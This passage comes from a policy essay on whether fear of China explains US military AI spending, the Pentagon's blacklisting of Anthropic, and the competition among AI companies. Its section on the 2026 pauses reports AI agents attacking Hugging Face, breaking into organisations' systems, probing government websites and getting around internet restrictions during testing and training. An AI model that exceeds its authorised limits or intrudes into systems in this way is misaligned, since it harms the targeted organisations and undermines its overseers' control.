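Officials attribute the increase to "lessons learned from recent conflicts". When the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) questioned the heads of the drone programmes in March, the hearing opened with the war in Ukraine, which had shown what small drones could do. More than a quarter of the reconciliation money for drones, $14.4 billion, would go to defending over 250 sites against enemy drones. Another quarter would go to a supply network of leased sites and thousands of containers that can keep autonomous systems working under attack. Such a network would suit a war across the Pacific, though officials do not name the region.

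China is therefore a good explanation for why the Pentagon started Replicator, but a weaker one for what happened afterwards. Nothing known about Chinese forces changed enough between the two budgets to justify a 240-fold increase. What officials had learned from Ukraine and Trump's January 2026 demand for a much larger military budget explain the timing better.

### Four agreements and a blacklist

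In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses for their most advanced models. Even if spent in full, the four agreements would come to less than 2 percent of the AI request for 2027. Hiring four competitors was a sensible choice for a government in a hurry, because the Pentagon could use whichever model was best at the time and carry on if it lost a supplier.

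The Pentagon lost Anthropic as a supplier within eight months. It had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, since March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. In September it began to insist that the model be available for all lawful uses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to give up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not accept those two.

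On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically used this label only for foreign adversaries. Hegseth could have just ended the contract, but he also required other military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

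He issued the designation under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on military supply chains | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on federal procurement |
| Ruling | August 27: the designation was "illegal and baseless" | September 25: the designation stands, by two votes to one |
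| Main reason | The government was retaliating for public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear the limits built into Claude |

The appeals judges said they did not disagree with the California ruling, because under the law they were applying, it does not matter why a company restricts its product. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), though the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. A government lawyer had said in August that the Pentagon would finish the removal by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

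On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no question important enough to justify a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

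### What the break says about fear of China

Hegseth's AI strategy had called for both the newest models and a clause in every contract permitting "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused the clause, Hegseth insisted on it, and the Pentagon gave up a leading model that its staff had used for almost a year. That choice shows how much he wanted freedom from suppliers' limits, but people disagree about whether he wanted it because of China.

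One view is that a government afraid of China would never have blacklisted Anthropic, which is among the strongest American AI companies and whose head thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials told the appeals court in October that the company's position strengthens America's global edge in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). By Gregory Meeks's account, the administration also blacklisted an American company during a period of about nine months in which it added no Chinese companies to its main trade blacklist.

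The other view is that a state expecting to fight China could not let a supplier decide which orders its software will follow. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considers necessary. If that happened in the first hours of a war, the Pentagon would have no time to switch to another model. It also had three other suppliers, so it may have thought that losing one would not slow it down much.

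Of the two limits that Anthropic kept, the one on autonomous weapons supports this second view better than the one on surveillance. The weapons limit could matter a great deal in a war with China. Chinese forces would try to jam the links between American drones and their operators, and a drone that has lost contact is useless unless it can choose targets itself. The other limit concerned surveillance of Americans. It is hard to see how that limit would help China win a war, so fear of China does not explain why the Pentagon refused it. A general principle against suppliers setting limits would explain both refusals, but a defence secretary could hold that principle whoever the enemy was.

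The evidence from California is worse for the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin found that it had, in an internal memo, given Anthropic's contacts with the press as the reason for raising the company's risk level. She also found that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could have cleared up if officials had asked. Officials seriously worried about software failing in a war would probably have asked. The Pentagon was also still phasing out Claude six months after calling it a risk, although replacing widely used software takes time.

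Even some of the Pentagon's supporters base their case on something other than China. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank told the appeals court that Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI were a reason to side with the government (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

Two days after the administration asked the appeals court not to rehear the case, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Pentagon had refused to accept a similar limit on autonomous weapons from Anthropic. Someone worried about China could defend both the agreement and the refusal, because Xi's promise restrains China too, while a clause in Anthropic's contract restrains only the United States. This is a good argument if Trump expects Xi to keep the promise, but nobody has explained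 how either country would check that the other was complying.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic counts against fear of China as the main motive, though not decisively. The Pentagon's contracts with the companies that replaced Anthropic would provide stronger evidence. If it has accepted similar limits in those contracts, it can't have thought such limits were intolerable in a war.

### Research and visas

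Weapons and software licences help in the next few years, but a decades-long contest with China also depends on basic research and the people who do it. The administration has mostly been cutting support for both.

The Pentagon's spending on basic research fell from $2.7 billion in 2025 to $2.4 billion in 2026, and its $2.1 billion request for 2027 would bring the cut to more than a fifth in two years. Its total science and technology budget would rise by more than a third over the same period. The total would fall by 8 percent from 2026 to 2027, but that comparison is misleading because Congress provided an extra $6.2 billion in 2026, which let the department start some work early. All of the growth since 2025 would be in advanced technology development, the stage closest to a finished weapon, while basic and applied research would both shrink.

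The White House proposed much deeper civilian cuts. In 2025 it asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the computer science research at American universities, from about $9 billion to about $4 billion. Congress refused most of the cut, but the proposal is still good evidence of the administration's priorities, because it would have saved only about a tenth of what the Pentagon later requested for the AI Arsenal.

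Visa policy changed in the same direction. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies and universities use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee applied to every nationality, while fear of spying might justify keeping out only some Chinese researchers. An Indian or French scientist who can't come to the United States might work in Europe or China instead. The policy on Chinese students was inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke many of their visas, especially in sensitive fields. In August, during trade talks with Beijing, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

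These decisions count against fear of China as the main driver because officials gave up advantages in the race with China for other goals, such as a smaller government, fewer immigrants or a trade deal. By contrast, when officials imposed the 2022 chip controls, they accepted losses for American companies in order to hold China back.

The administration has an answer to each complaint. It proposed to spare AI and quantum computing from the worst of the science cuts. The Pentagon says that the research it dropped was failing, duplicated other work or was not specific to defence, and that companies would probably pay for some of it. In November 2025 Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and government data to speed up scientific discovery. He defended the visa fee by saying that companies were replacing American workers with cheaper foreign ones, and his order allows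 exceptions in the national interest.

Some of this is reasonable, since private companies spend far more on AI than the government does, and a smaller grant budget will not slow the next model. But companies seldom pay for research that may take twenty years to become useful, and many of the people they hire trained on federal grants, often after coming from abroad. The visa exceptions help only if officials grant them quickly, because a young researcher choosing between countries may not wait for a decision.

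Someone who expects the race to end within a few years could be very afraid of China and still not care about research or immigration, because a student who starts a doctorate now would finish too late to matter. The administration cannot easily make this argument, because Sriram Krishnan doubts that AGI is near and David Sacks judged success by market share over several years. Research and immigration matter most in a long contest like the one they expect.

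## Whom the AI companies are racing

Several American companies build AI models of similar quality, so American officials can replace one supplier with another. The heads of these companies usually describe a race with China when they address the government. Their private messages, reports to shareholders and spending are better evidence of which rivals they have in mind when they set salaries, buy chips and choose release dates.

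### What OpenAI's founders wrote

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company and Sam Altman, claiming they had abandoned its charitable purpose. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. Each side picked emails that helped its case, but the dispute was about money and control, so neither had an obvious reason to hide what the founders thought about China.

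In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". His reasoning closely resembles the race argument, with Google in China's place.

OpenAI's founders also made expensive decisions with Google in mind. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each the next day. Two months later, Musk approved even higher offers to recruits, because otherwise "we will get whipped by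 Deepmind". OpenAI was a non-profit, so Musk was donating money to compete with Google and had no shares that would gain value if OpenAI won.

Musk feared what Google would do if it won the race. He wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed him that they also feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote mainly to warn Musk against putting himself in a position to do the same.

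OpenAI's founders discussed China in one published exchange. On July 21, 2017, Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about Beijing's new AI plan and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed turning the non-profit into a for-profit company in 2018 and into a government project at an unspecified date.

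China was an extra reason for OpenAI's move towards profit, which its leaders were already planning before this exchange. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A memo Sutskever wrote that week shows why they needed money. He wanted thousands more chips, and he compared OpenAI's computing power with Google's. The day before Musk forwarded the article, Sutskever listed designing the for-profit structure among the coming tasks. China may have mattered more to the idea of a government project, but the rest of Brockman's reply is redacted.

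According to the *New Yorker*, Altman also told American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". None of the published emails mentions such a project. Altman may have discussed it by phone, and some emails are still private. But the founders were discussing both Beijing's plan and how to raise money, so it would have been natural to bring up the project.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He supported a proposal by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for the research by selling cars. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand on its own, but with a "better red than dead" outlook. This Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a close race. In the charter it adopted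 that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

When the lawsuit came to trial in the spring of 2026, both sides still named Google as the original rival. Fortune (2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours people over digital life. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google. In these reports, China has no role in either side's account.

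Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, also described a race among companies. He testified that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", according to ABC News. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore does little to settle why the founders acted as they did.

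Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that after he presented ways to avoid an international arms race, Brockman suggested making money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. If Hedley is right, Brockman was at least briefly willing to consider China as a customer, which is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of Chinese AI, though OpenAI did not carry out the plan.

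Almost all the emails were written before spring 2019, nearly six years before DeepSeek released R1. They are good evidence of why OpenAI's founders started racing, but executives may have come to fear China since then.

### Who is close behind

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

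The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats this as evidence of much fiercer competition among laboratories. But Epoch counts models, not companies, so an OpenAI model that beats OpenAI's previous best counts as a new leader. By Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. Epoch also counts any increase in score, even one too small to be statistically reliable.

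During those 23 days, OpenAI reacted strongly to losing the lead. Early in December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and postponed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and regained the top position. It must have been developing the model before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the release was not purely a response to Google, but OpenAI did delay a new source of revenue to compete with an American rival.

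The table gives a prominent model from each of nine companies, with Epoch's score as of June 2026.

| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
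| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The scores could be off by several points, so the order of companies with similar scores is unreliable. But Anthropic was clearly OpenAI's closest competitor, and almost matched GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days after its release. Alibaba's model scored about the same as one that Google had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

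Meta's model was only slightly ahead of Alibaba's, and xAI's scored below all four Chinese models in the table. An executive at Meta or xAI could worry about Chinese competition for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had most to fear from each other.

In the earlier example of a leader with two pursuers, which pursuer sets the pace depends on how far behind each one is and on its enmity towards the leader. Suppose OpenAI is seven weeks ahead of Anthropic and seven months, or about 30 weeks, ahead of a Chinese company. Anthropic is about a quarter as far behind as the Chinese company, so it sets the pace if its enmity is more than about a quarter as great. If the Chinese company were instead four months behind, the lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models since January 2026, the threshold would be about 40 percent.

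These figures are rough because the model treats the lead as a difference in capability, not time, and nobody has measured enmity. The emails suggest that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI's founders strongly disliked the idea of Google winning. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, so they would probably mind if OpenAI won. But if they trusted OpenAI to build AGI safely and share the benefits, OpenAI could be careful even with Anthropic a few weeks behind. The charter's promise to help a careful competitor expresses this attitude, though no company has yet had to keep such a promise.

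### Why they spend so much

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the money is for data centres and the equipment inside them. Executives have to persuade shareholders that this spending will be profitable, and can be sued for misleading them. Their statements to investors are therefore better evidence of their commercial motives than their statements to Congress.

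On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Officials reason the same way about China, but Pichai was talking about Google's own losses, and his argument would hold even if all of Google's competitors were American.

Microsoft's annual report from the same month names Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as competitors to its AI products, but no Chinese company. Such lists are only modest evidence, because lawyers write them to warn investors about risks and some companies avoid naming rivals. Amazon's reports, for example, describe only types of competitor, so the absence of Chinese companies from them isn't evidence either way.

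Mark Zuckerberg did mention China to investors. On a call in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he predicted a single global standard for open-source AI and said it should be American for the country's sake. Meta was then publishing its own Llama models, so a Chinese standard would have hurt its business as well as the country. He had announced Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion that year four days after R1's release, too soon for a company to have drawn up a plan of that size in response.

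In a 2023 pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This prediction applied the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to companies, and investors who believed it had to choose a winner quickly. So far it looks wrong. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June 2026, and their competitors were only months behind. Amodei later made a similar argument about countries, writing after R1's release that a temporary American lead might become a durable advantage.

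If one of the four large companies lost revenue, most of it would go to the other three. A bank that leaves Microsoft's cloud will probably move to Amazon's or Google's, because few large American businesses would give their data to a Chinese provider. Chinese open-weight models can even bring business to American hosting companies. For example, Epoch tested some versions of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM through Fireworks and Together, two American companies that run other developers' models for a fee.

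Officials' fear of China may still have increased the spending indirectly. Officials who fear China are more willing to approve power plants and data centres, which makes the investment cheaper. But the companies would take advantage of this whether or not they shared the fear.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced work without an agreement that competitors would do the same. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

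| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests |
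| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

The Associated Press instead connected the September pause to OpenAI's agents having probed American government websites over the summer. Both accounts concern problems with OpenAI's own systems, and none of the reasons the two companies reportedly gave for stopping involved China. OpenAI set no date for ending the September pause and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

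A short pause uses up a larger share of a company's lead over a close rival than over a distant one. If OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic and seven months ahead of China, stopping everything for two weeks would have used up almost 30 percent of its lead over Anthropic but only about 7 percent of its lead over China. OpenAI did not stop everything in August, so its actual pause used up less. The comparison suggests that the commercial risk of pausing came mainly from other American companies, and OpenAI accepted that risk anyway.

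The pauses are evidence against the idea that these companies treat every week as decisive, but the companies may still fear China. An executive who thought the American lead was large could take the time to fix a dangerous model before continuing, as Aschenbrenner recommended. He might even pause because of China, since a model that escapes its controls could expose secrets that Chinese competitors want.

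Self-interest could also explain the pauses. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, customers and new laws, and might stop for those reasons even if its executives cared little about catastrophic risk. The shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint than the two-week pause, because OpenAI gave up months of possible sales. Even so, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI shelved the release out of caution or on legal advice.

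These decisions weaken one common argument against regulation, that the delay would let China win the race. OpenAI chose to stop for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot easily claim that a safety review of the same length would lose the race. It could still object that officials might choose the wrong moment or take longer than they promised.

### When companies do respond to China

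On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman called it impressive, welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but this was on schedule. Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks. DeepSeek may still have influenced other releases or OpenAI's decision to let people use o3-mini for free.

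Meta reportedly set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its models so cheaply. This fits Epoch's ranking, in which Meta's nearest competitors include Chinese companies. Meta also competed directly with DeepSeek for developers who wanted open-weight models.

OpenAI's clearest change of policy in response to Chinese models came in August 2025, when it published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman gave Chinese competition as a reason, telling CNBC that otherwise the world would mostly have built on Chinese open-source models. But OpenAI limited what it gave away by keeping its best models closed. Epoch scores the larger of the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, at 140.6, below an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in July. GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

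The Chinese releases of 2026 put more pressure on American companies to publish models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, less than a month after Moonshot's Kimi K3. With the release, Zuckerberg asked for fewer American restrictions on open models, according to the Hindustan Times. The timing suggests Meta may have been responding to Moonshot, but Meta had been publishing models for years and needed a way back into that market after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers.

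American companies have also tried to stop Chinese ones from copying their models through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, Anthropic had good reason to worry about Chinese competitors, but a company would object to such copying wherever the copier was based. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off most of OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

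Refusing Chinese customers is more revealing, because it costs money. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped selling to companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese companies. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion.

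Anthropic said that Chinese-owned customers might have to share data with the Chinese government or might use Claude to develop competing AI. Protecting its models from distillation explains part of the ban, but fear of China better explains why Anthropic would turn away a Chinese-owned shoe company in Singapore that wanted help with its accounts. Anthropic may also have hoped the ban would win goodwill in Washington, but less than six months later the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.
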